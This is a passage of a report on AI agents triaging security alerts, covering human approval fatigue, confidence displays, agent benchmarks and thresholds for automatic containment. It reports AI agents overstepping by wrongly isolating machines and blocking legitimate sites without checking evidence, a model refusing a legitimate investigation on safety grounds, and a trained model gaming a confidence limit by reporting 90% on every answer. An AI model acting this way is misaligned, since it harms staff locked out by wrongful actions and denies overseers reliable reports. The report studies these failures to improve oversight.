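The largest measurement of routine approval comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove users were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

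Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and an analyst asked to isolate a payment server would presumably be more careful. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a SOC shouldn't assume its own approvals work until it has tested them.

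People caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. They were less likely to catch a command when the check had missed it, which supports the suspicion that an agent's real misses are harder for people to catch than the ones Bono planted.

Asking for approval less often isn't enough to make human review effective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked about every action let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote rules about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11, but the group let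 through about 60% of the seven, because they chose "ask" for most of their rules and then usually approved the requests.

Yan's participants were members of the public handling tasks such as purchases and messages, so the percentages won't transfer to a SOC. But they show that a team can cut the number of requests and still get poor decisions on the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent has earned people's trust. If a SOC uses its approval rate to decide when to give an agent more freedom, it could be basing that decision on its analysts' fatigue.

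### How should an agent show its confidence?

An agent can report how confident it is so that reviewers can concentrate on doubtful cases, but this can also mislead them. In a study with phishing and intrusion tasks, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people sometimes gave up a correct answer because the model was confidently wrong. They also ignored correct advice when the model sounded unsure. Changing how confident an agent sounds could therefore reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

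*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four displays in a simulated SOC. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified four alerts with each display.

| What the display showed | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% |
| Short written reason | 71% |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% |

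The confidence bar alone did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. The difference between the top two displays wasn't statistically significant. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, cautions that the sample is small. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether any of the displays beat working alone. Rajhans recommends written reasons as the main display for junior staff, which is odd because novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

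More detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions and a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw doubtful words highlighted. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. No display reliably improved accuracy. People may mistake an uncertainty display for a completed check and stop making their own.

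A score also needs a threshold for action. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive one from the costs of the two mistakes:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, so an analyst should escalate anything with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack. The phishing trial's four-to-one scoring gives a threshold of 20%. An analyst with the 1-in-9 hunch described earlier (about 11%) should have agreed with the agent under the trial's scoring, but should escalate the email in a SOC with ten-to-one costs. A display showing "89% likely benign" pushes her toward closing it in both cases.

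The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, so Chowdhury and Tanvir first adjust the model's scores to match how often alerts really are attacks. They report that their method greatly reduces harmful missed attacks in a simulation. But they compare it with simulated analysts who escalate only at probabilities above 70%, a rule that guarantees many misses. Nobody has yet shown that real analysts make better decisions with this display.

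### Reviews that find mistakes

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, or looks at evidence the agent hasn't already interpreted. Some mistakes are visible in the agent's own report. In one of the tickets Banstola and colleagues studied, an alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background reading, and the assistant reported the malware as if it were on the computer. The same draft said there was no matching activity there, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction. Bono made sure the planted explanations had no obvious contradictions, so an analyst who read only the explanation had little chance of noticing those mistakes and needed to look at the email itself.

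*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A SOC could apply both findings by showing the reviewer the raw records and asking for a verdict before revealing the agent's. This takes longer, so it suits a small number of cases.

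Choosing those cases well saves a lot of time. In the 1,000-email example, suppose that half of the 24 missed attacks are among the agent's 100 lowest-confidence benign verdicts. Reviewing those 100 emails without seeing the verdicts would take about 4 hours and catch about 10 attacks, if reviewers did as well as the Control group. The full 26-hour review catches 13 attacks.

How much human review achieves depends on whether the agent's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes and whether its answers are hidden from the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers helped when the model was right but didn't help meaningfully when it was wrong. This pattern didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing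 the model's answers. For a suspicious email, a reviewer could answer separately whether the sender's domain is genuine and where the link leads.

An agent can also be wrong when it is confident, so the SOC should add a random sample of its other benign verdicts to the review. If perfect reviewers checked 100 random benign verdicts and found no attacks, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of benign verdicts were wrong. In the example, 3% of the benign pile is 26 attacks, more than the agent actually missed. The SOC would need to accumulate samples over weeks or months to estimate the agent's recall with much precision.

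A SOC can get an answer more quickly by planting cases. It can put known attacks into the agent's queue to measure how many the agent misses, and wrong verdicts into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. How the SOC describes the results also matters. In the 1,000-email example, "97% of benign verdicts are right" and "the agent misses one attack in five" are both true of the same agent, but the first would probably make a reviewer much less careful.

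The last requirement is a manageable workload. A team with four hours a week for checking benign emails can check about 100 properly. It should set that limit in advance rather than assign 882 and have reviewers approve them without proper checks. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also suggests spreading the work over several short sessions. If reviewers still miss planted mistakes after these changes, the SOC shouldn't count the approval step as a safeguard.

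## How reliable are agents that no one checks?

When nobody reviews an agent's work, the case for an attack it judges benign stays closed, and a harmless event it judges malicious can lock someone out of their laptop or account for the day. Several research teams ran agents without human help in 2025 and 2026, using attacks they had staged or recorded so that they knew the right answers. The agent in one test recognized 97% of the attacks, while the best model in another found less than 4% of the malicious events. Much of the difference comes from what each team gave the agent at the start.

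### Starting from an alert

The 97% comes from *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and tested the company's own agent, without naming its model. They staged 794 cases in Amazon cloud accounts, based on 129 patterns from past security incidents. Of these cases, 475 were attacks, such as a thief using leaked access keys to copy files out, and 319 were harmless events that looked like attacks. For each case, the agent received an alert, searched the account's activity logs and gave a verdict.

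It missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless events, so it dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced human analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those analysts were handling other cases under time pressure, so the comparison is rough. The 73.4% is also a little doubtful, because the paper's rates for the four types of alert average about 69%.

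Even an agent that correctly clears 73.4% of harmless cases would cause trouble in an ordinary SOC, where attacks make up far less than the 60% of cases in this test. If 20 of every 1,000 alerts came from attacks, an agent with these error rates would find 19 of them but also flag about 260 harmless alerts. If it had permission to contain whatever it flagged, about 13 of every 14 containments would be responses to harmless alerts.

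The cases were also designed to be solvable. Engineers rejected about 15% of the generated variations because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence, and they built each false alarm so that an investigation would clearly show it was harmless. Real alerts often stay ambiguous no matter how long an analyst investigates them.

The agent found about 42% of the facts that experts expected an investigation to add to the alert. The true average is probably lower, because the figures for individual attack types range from 18% to 42%. The agent scored lowest on malicious files because the cloud logs don't record what happens inside a machine. An unchecked agent could therefore correctly call an incident malicious and still leave the SOC unaware of most of what the intruder did.

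Agents can miss attacks even when they start from an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

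The agents' search records help explain this. ReAct, a basic agent loop and one of the five designs, dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, but 30% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as evidence that there was no attack, though it may only mean that they searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Telling an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

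Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that splits the job between several agents. One investigates and commits to a verdict. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks.

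This is a big improvement, but Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying what went wrong on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also easy to separate from the harmless ones, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of them with no false alarms. The study is therefore better evidence that a badly organized agent can fail on easy alerts than that AIDA would succeed on hard ones.

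### Searching without an alert

An alert about the accountant's 2 a.m. sign-in gives an agent an account and a time to investigate. Without an alert, the agent has only the logs and has to decide what would count as suspicious before it can search for it.

In April 2026, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar) tested models on this harder task. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing a recorded attack and had to give the exact times of the malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of them on average. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse, and no model found every event in any run.

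To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for each attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Chona and colleagues consider this the minimum for working unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least half the events for 5 of the 13 tactics, and the other four models did so for none.

The 3.8% is the share of malicious records the model found, not the share of attacks. A single attack can leave hundreds of malicious records, and an analyst may need only a few to open an investigation. But a SOC that has found 4 records out of 100 doesn't know which machines to clean. The correct answers came from detection rules in Sigma, a widely shared format, so a SIEM running the same rules would presumably have flagged these events without AI. That is a good argument for having conventional software search the raw logs and giving an agent the alerts.

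Kumar heads Simbian, a company that sells AI tools for SOCs. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian also ran a larger version of the test, with 11 models and more than 880 runs, and that no model passed. MSSP Alert's *new simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of ai models* lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the failures and gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average score of 46%. This score is probably an average across tactics, since it is far too high to be a share of events.

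Simbian benefits if models look unreliable without extra software around them. SecurityBrief quotes the company's claim that it gets "95% accuracy in production" by adding such software. Accuracy figures like this one mean little without precision and recall.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests how well agents can search security logs to answer specific questions about an attack. The questions give the agents some direction. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.606 out of 1.

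*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well 23 models could investigate attacks on cloud servers and write a cleanup plan. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked ten servers and saved a copy of each server's disk. Only 30–40% of their actions set off alerts. They gave the agents the disk copies and some of the alerts, and left them to find the rest of the attack. The agents didn't carry out their plans. The table shows results for one recent model from each of the eight families.

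| Model | Score for finding problems | Score for cleanup plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 43.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

No model both found every problem and planned a complete cleanup for any server. The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. A typical plan would stop the malicious program and delete its file, but leave out changing the stolen passwords or checking that the server still worked.

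The models found most of the malicious files, programs and connections, with an average score of 75%, but scored only 59% on *persistence mechanisms*, the changes an intruder makes to survive a restart or a cleanup. A SOC that followed a model's plan without checking it could close the case while the intruder still had a way back in. A conventional scanner scored only 44% and 2% on the same two tasks, so the agents would add a lot to a SOC that relies on scanning alone.

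Claude Opus 4.7's lead depends on leaving out one of the ten servers, which it declined to investigate on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its score for finding problems to 71%, behind Qwen3.7 Max and several other models. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, did the grading, although security experts had written the 280 points they graded.

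| Test | What the agent starts with | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | An alert, with enough evidence available to settle it | 97.1% of attacks recognized |
| Wang and colleagues | A hacked server's disk and alerts for some of the attacker's actions | 79% of the points for finding problems |
| *ExCyTIn-Bench* | Logs and specific questions | 0.606 out of 1 |
| Chona and colleagues | Logs only | 3.8% of malicious events flagged |

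The tests measure different things, so the size of each drop means little, but the order makes sense because agents miss more of the attack when they have less information.

Newer models will probably do better. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus's score for finding problems rose from 69.5% in version 4.5 to 79.0% in version 4.7. Commercial products may do better or worse than the models inside them, and Vectra AI notes that no benchmark yet compares the products.

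### When the agent can act

OpenSec, a simulator released in January 2026, lets models act to contain an attack. Its developer reports results for eight models, with 40 episodes each, in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026).

In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. The model has 15 steps to respond. At each step it can read logs, emails or alerts, or it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset an account. The simulator scores only the actions the model takes, not those it proposes.

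| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
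| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also contained harmless things. GPT-5.2 contained something in all 40 episodes and something harmless in 33 of them. It repeatedly blocked legitimate billing and HR sites and isolated the machine an attacker would typically move to next. In most cases it hadn't first looked up trusted evidence about the target, so it seems to have relied on what usually happens in such attacks.

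These percentages count episodes, and the error rate per action is lower. GPT-5.2 made about 45 wrongful containments for every 100 correct ones, so about 31% of its containments were wrong, compared with about 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 17% for GPT-5.2 Codex.

The more cautious models let more attacks succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker tried to send out the data in all 15. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained something in every episode but had twice the rate of wrongful containment, so a model that gets better at investigating doesn't necessarily become more careful about acting.

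The test settings may exaggerate the problem. In *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without step-by-step reasoning, which a company would probably turn on for an agent that can disable accounts. Forty episodes is also a small sample, so GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Nobody has tested human analysts on the same episodes, and the latest published results date from February 2026, so they exclude newer models.

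Text written by attackers can also mislead a model that reads it in logs.

### What happens to the attacks a model closes?

OpenSec tests a model largely on its own. In a working SOC, other software decides which events become alerts, and how much the agent's mistakes matter depends on what that software passes on. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates the whole chain. The simulated company is based on Google's public descriptions of its own systems and has 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

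Detection software first gives every suspicious signal a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. It then combines the signals about each person or machine into a risk score, *r*:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which exceeds the alert threshold of 0.7. Signals from rules that fire constantly count for less, so if a rule fires 90 times a day, each of its signals keeps only a tenth of its strength. The risk halves every six hours, which reduces the effect of old signals.

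In the first experiment, every alert went to a language model, which could close it or leave it for an analyst. The scored period included 73 attacks. The detection software raised alerts for 39 of them, so the other 34 never reached the model.

| Who closes alerts | False alarms a day | Attacks with an alert still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |

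Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and Flash-Lite did so for 17 (44%). No analyst would have seen these attacks, and a manager who tracked only the number of open alerts would have considered the project a success.

Letting Gemini 4 run its own searches reduced the number of attacks it lost from 12 to 9, but left 9.3 false alarms a day. Flash-Lite also lost fewer attacks, 11 instead of 17, when it could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the risk score was below 0.9. However, its false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

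### A fixed policy in front of the model

Canale then built a better version of the chain, in which the detection rules suit the company's normal activity and risk spreads between linked people, devices and services. Suspicion of an account, for example, also raises suspicion of its owner's laptop. A fixed policy sends rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. It lets the model close any other alert, but only if the model is at least 90% confident that the alert is benign.

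The detection software caught 127 of the 209 attacks across three simulated periods. The policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so only 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8 and missed none of those 25 attacks.

Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. The better chain raises several alerts per attack because risk spreads between linked accounts and machines. The model therefore misses an attack only if it closes every alert for that attack.

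The policy accounts for only part of the benefit. In one of the simulated periods, 37% of the attacks still had an open alert when Gemini 4 handled alerts from the original detection software, compared with 67% when it handled alerts from the improved software, with the same number of false alarms. The confidence limit kept alerts open for four more attacks across all three periods, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. A SOC that added such a policy to poor detection software should expect a much smaller benefit.

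The perfect record ended when Canale ran the finished system on three new periods and Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The detection software also missed most attacks of types added after Canale tuned its rules. In the first three periods, it caught only 14 of 81 of these, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types. Limits on closing alerts can't prevent these misses because the attacks never trigger an alert.

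A confidence limit also fails if the model's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Canale trained a small model, which a company could run on its own computers, to do the same triage. The model reported 90% confidence in every answer, exactly enough to pass the limit, and missed 15 of the 25 attacks. A version with twice as much training missed none, although it left 10.2 false alarms a day.

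In that setting, further training by trial and error, with rewards for good verdicts, made the small model wrongly close more alerts for attack types that Canale had kept out of the training. It wrongly closed 36% of these alerts before the extra training and between 43% and 86% afterward, depending on the run.

The rewards may explain this. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 0.4, a threshold far too high for a SOC. Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and increasing the penalty for closing an attack fivefold had mixed results.

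### Speed against attacks stopped

Canale also used the run with 73 attacks to simulate acting directly on the model's verdicts, and compared this with having a person review every alert. In the automated version, software immediately isolated the account or machine if the model was at least 80% confident that the alert was malicious. It closed alerts that the model called benign and sent the rest to a person.

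| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped roughly half as many attacks. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against harmless activity.

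The speed advantage of automatic containment is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Human review contained half of its 32 attacks, or about 16, within 28.7 minutes, which is almost exactly CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. Automatic containment stopped at most 17 in that time, because it stopped only 17 in total. On this rough comparison, the two approaches contain about the same number of attacks before a typical intruder spreads, and human review then contains another 16. Automation would look better against faster intruders, or at a company with nobody on shift.

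The simulation probably overstates how well human reviewers perform, though. Canale describes the reviewer as a delay based on working hours and gives no error rate, whereas the analysts in the phishing trial made many mistakes. Canale also doesn't say which model supplied the verdicts, or test automatic containment with the improved detection software and the fixed policy. That combination might have stopped more attacks.

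A more serious problem is that these runs include about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, far more than a real company of that size would face. With so many attacks, 14 of the software's 16 daily actions were against real attacks. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the software would take about one correct action and 14 wrong ones a week.

Canale alone designed the simulated company, the attacks, the detection software, the policy and the scoring. Canale has published the code and results so others can check them, but even the new test periods came from the same simulator. The simulator also records every kind of activity and, by default, links accounts to devices perfectly, which few companies manage. Canale acknowledges that this favors the system. When Canale ran the detection software on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos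 National Laboratory, where a team of testers had broken in, it detected the intruders' activity only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

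## Which actions can be taken without asking a person?

Whether an agent can act without asking a person depends on how much harm a mistaken action would cause and how much damage an attacker could do while the SOC waits for approval. An agent that raises many false alarms may still be accurate enough to isolate laptops on its own, even though a much more accurate agent may need permission to shut down a payment server.

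### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the chance that an attack is real, *D* the extra loss from waiting for approval if it is, and *W* the cost of a wrongful action. Suppose for now that review is free and reviewers never make mistakes. Asking first then costs *D* whenever the attack is real, or *pD* on average. Acting at once costs *W* whenever the alarm is false, or (1 − *p*)*W* on average. So software should act at once when

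pD > (1 − p)W, which is the same as p > W / (W + D)

In a hypothetical case, software suspects malware on a laptop. Isolating a harmless laptop would cost $500 in lost work, and waiting during a real attack would cost $20,000 because the intruder would reach other machines. Isolating the laptop therefore costs less on average than waiting if the chance of an attack is above 500 / 20,500, or 2.4%. At a 3% chance, isolating 100 such laptops would waste $48,500 on the 97 harmless ones but save $60,000 on the other three.

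Now suppose software detects a possible intruder on a payment server. Stopping the server by mistake would cost $200,000 in lost sales, and waiting during a real attack would cost $50,000. The threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%.

This resembles Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold for escalating an alert, but *D* is only the damage that the delay adds, not the whole cost of a missed attack. *D* therefore changes with the time of day. If an analyst can answer within a minute, waiting might cost only $500 in the laptop case, which raises the threshold to 50%. A SOC could reasonably require approval during office hours and let software isolate the same laptop at 3 a.m.

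*D* also assumes that the action works. If the intruder has already copied the employee's password, isolating the laptop might prevent only half the damage, which would double the threshold to 4.8%.

### Reviewers who cost money and make mistakes

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derives a general version of this threshold for an assistant that reads email and offers to schedule meetings. The paper then lets the assistant ask the user first, which produces two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

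The same approach works for a SOC. Suppose that each review costs $5 of an analyst's time, and that an attack nobody stops costs $100,000 in the laptop case and $500,000 in the server case. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who makes mistakes at the same rate as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial. Those analysts rejected 12% of the real attacks the agent flagged and accepted 54% of its false alarms.

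| Action | Reviewer | Do nothing if *p* is below | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | Perfect | 0.006% | 2.4% |
| Isolate the laptop | As in the phishing trial | 0.4% | 0.75% |
| Stop the payment server | Perfect | 0.001% | 80% |
| Stop the payment server | As in the phishing trial | 21% | 47% |

With a perfect reviewer, asking is the best choice across a wide range of attack probabilities. With the error-prone reviewer, that range shrinks from both ends. When an attack is unlikely, asking leads to many wrongful isolations because the reviewer accepts about half the false alarms. When an attack is likely, asking delays the response, and the reviewer sometimes rejects a real attack.

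It would be alarming to let software stop a payment server on a 47% chance of an attack. That threshold is based on trial participants sorting emails, and someone deciding whether to halt a company's sales would surely look harder. If the reviewer rejects only 2% of real attacks and accepts 10% of false alarms, the upper threshold rises to 75%, close to the 80% for a perfect reviewer.

The $5 barely affects any single decision, but it matters more with thousands of requests, because analysts run out of time and every request waits longer, which raises *D* for each one.

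### Why most alarms are false

The base-rate problem also makes an 80% chance that a flagged alert comes from a real attack harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose that 1% of alerts come from real attacks, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 alerts, it flags 95 of the 100 real ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged alerts, about 16%, come from real attacks.

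Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 1999. He concluded that a detector's performance is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognizes attacks. In the example, raising recall from 95% to 100% would increase the detector's precision only from 16% to 17%, but cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.24% would increase it to 80%.

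A 16% chance of a real attack is far too low to justify stopping the payment server, but well above the 2.4% needed to justify isolating a laptop. Isolating all 590 laptops would waste about $250,000 of work and avoid $1.9 million of damage. Employees would still see about five wrongful isolations for every correct one, and might well pressure the company to turn the software off. At the 0.01% attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, precision would be too low to justify isolating even a laptop.

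One remedy is to wait for more evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the event, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the chance of an attack rises from 16% to about 78%. A third raises it to almost 99%. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, an engineer making emergency repairs at midnight could set off all three. Requiring all three to agree also reduces recall to 86% and gives the attacker more time.

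### What software already does alone

Companies have long let software other than playbooks act alone where a mistake does little harm or the evidence is strong. Antivirus programs block files they identify as malware, and mail filters quarantine suspicious messages, which an administrator can release later. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* lists more drastic steps that Microsoft's software can take automatically, including suspending users, resetting their passwords and isolating devices. An isolated device keeps its connection to the Defender service, so the SOC can clean it remotely or reconnect it after a false alarm.

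Microsoft also sells *automatic attack disruption*, software that acts during an attack. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines signals from email, accounts, devices and online applications into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and contains it. The software can disable an account or cut off a device. It can also "contain" a user, which stops protected devices from accepting the account's connections but leaves the account active.

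Microsoft puts the precision of these containments at 99% or higher, "based on real production data". This would be well above the payment server's 80% threshold, and high precision is plausible because containment requires several kinds of evidence. But Microsoft doesn't say how many containments or what period the figure covers, and its own models and experts help decide which containments were right. It also doesn't report recall.

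Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode and then releases them gradually. Any SOC could do the same by running a playbook for a month in a mode that only logs the actions it would have taken, then checking how many would have been wrong.

According to Microsoft, an administrator can undo a containment by selecting the device and choosing "Release from containment", or by selecting the user and choosing "Undo". This requires the Security Administrator role, so a wrongly contained user may have to wait overnight if nobody with that role is on duty. Companies can also exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses in advance. Microsoft advises against this because exemptions weaken the protection, and an attacker who reaches an exempt device would face no automatic containment there.

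### One mistake, many customers

The threshold treats each mistake separately, but a single fault can trigger thousands of wrongful actions at once.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) gives a first-hand account of one such case. On Saturday, April 19, 2025, an administrator couldn't sign in to Teams, Microsoft's chat application. Entra ID, the Microsoft service that checks sign-ins, had marked his account as high-risk because of "leaked credentials". Administrators elsewhere reported that Entra ID had blocked several of their accounts.

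Microsoft told customers it had discovered the day before that it was wrongly storing some users' login tokens in its internal logs. It canceled the tokens as a precaution, and the procedure accidentally generated alerts that the accounts might be compromised. The credentials hadn't leaked, and Microsoft had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* instead reports that Microsoft blamed the rollout of a new app. The administrator's logs show that the app arrived seconds before it forced him to sign in again, so the app may simply have been the tool that canceled the tokens. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention the app and dates the alerts to April 20, a day after this lockout.

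Asking for approval might not have prevented the lockouts, because a warning about leaked credentials looks trustworthy when it comes from Microsoft. A better safeguard would have been to consider how much harm waiting would do. The administrator points out that leaked credentials aren't a huge problem for an account with strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. *D* is small for such an account, so the software should require more evidence before locking it.

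A year later, Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, mistakenly flagged certificates that Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026) gives the account of DigiCert, which issues the certificates. DigiCert said that a Defender update had classified some of them as a Trojan and that Microsoft had confirmed a fault in Defender's detection logic. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) dates the update to April 30 and reports that Defender removed trusted certificates from some machines.

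Notebookcheck traces the mistake to a real attack. Intruders had gained the ability to issue some DigiCert software-signing certificates, and DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. Microsoft quickly released a rule to catch malware signed with them, but made it too broad. Hanspal calls the April incident "a separate event", which is true of the certificates involved, though DigiCert also has an interest in having the two incidents seen as separate. Microsoft designed its next update to restore the deleted certificates automatically, which limited the damage.

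In September 2026, Microsoft Defender blocked links to Google Search in emails and Teams messages for about seven and a half hours. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that Microsoft blamed "inaccurate" behavior in its threat detection, and that nobody outside the company knows how many people the blocking affected.

All three cases involve Microsoft, whose mistakes attract attention because its products are so widely used, so they don't show that it makes more mistakes than its competitors. The published explanations don't attribute any of the cases to an AI agent. The cases show that *W* can be much larger when many wrong actions happen at once. A help desk that can release one laptop in an hour can't release 5,000 in an hour, so the delay costs more than $500 per laptop.

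### The alert that waited 58 hours

Capita, a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services, made the opposite mistake. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £14 million.

The penalty notice from the ICO gives a detailed timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 22, 2023, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
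| 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| About 08:50 | A second alert warns the SOC about the missed response target |
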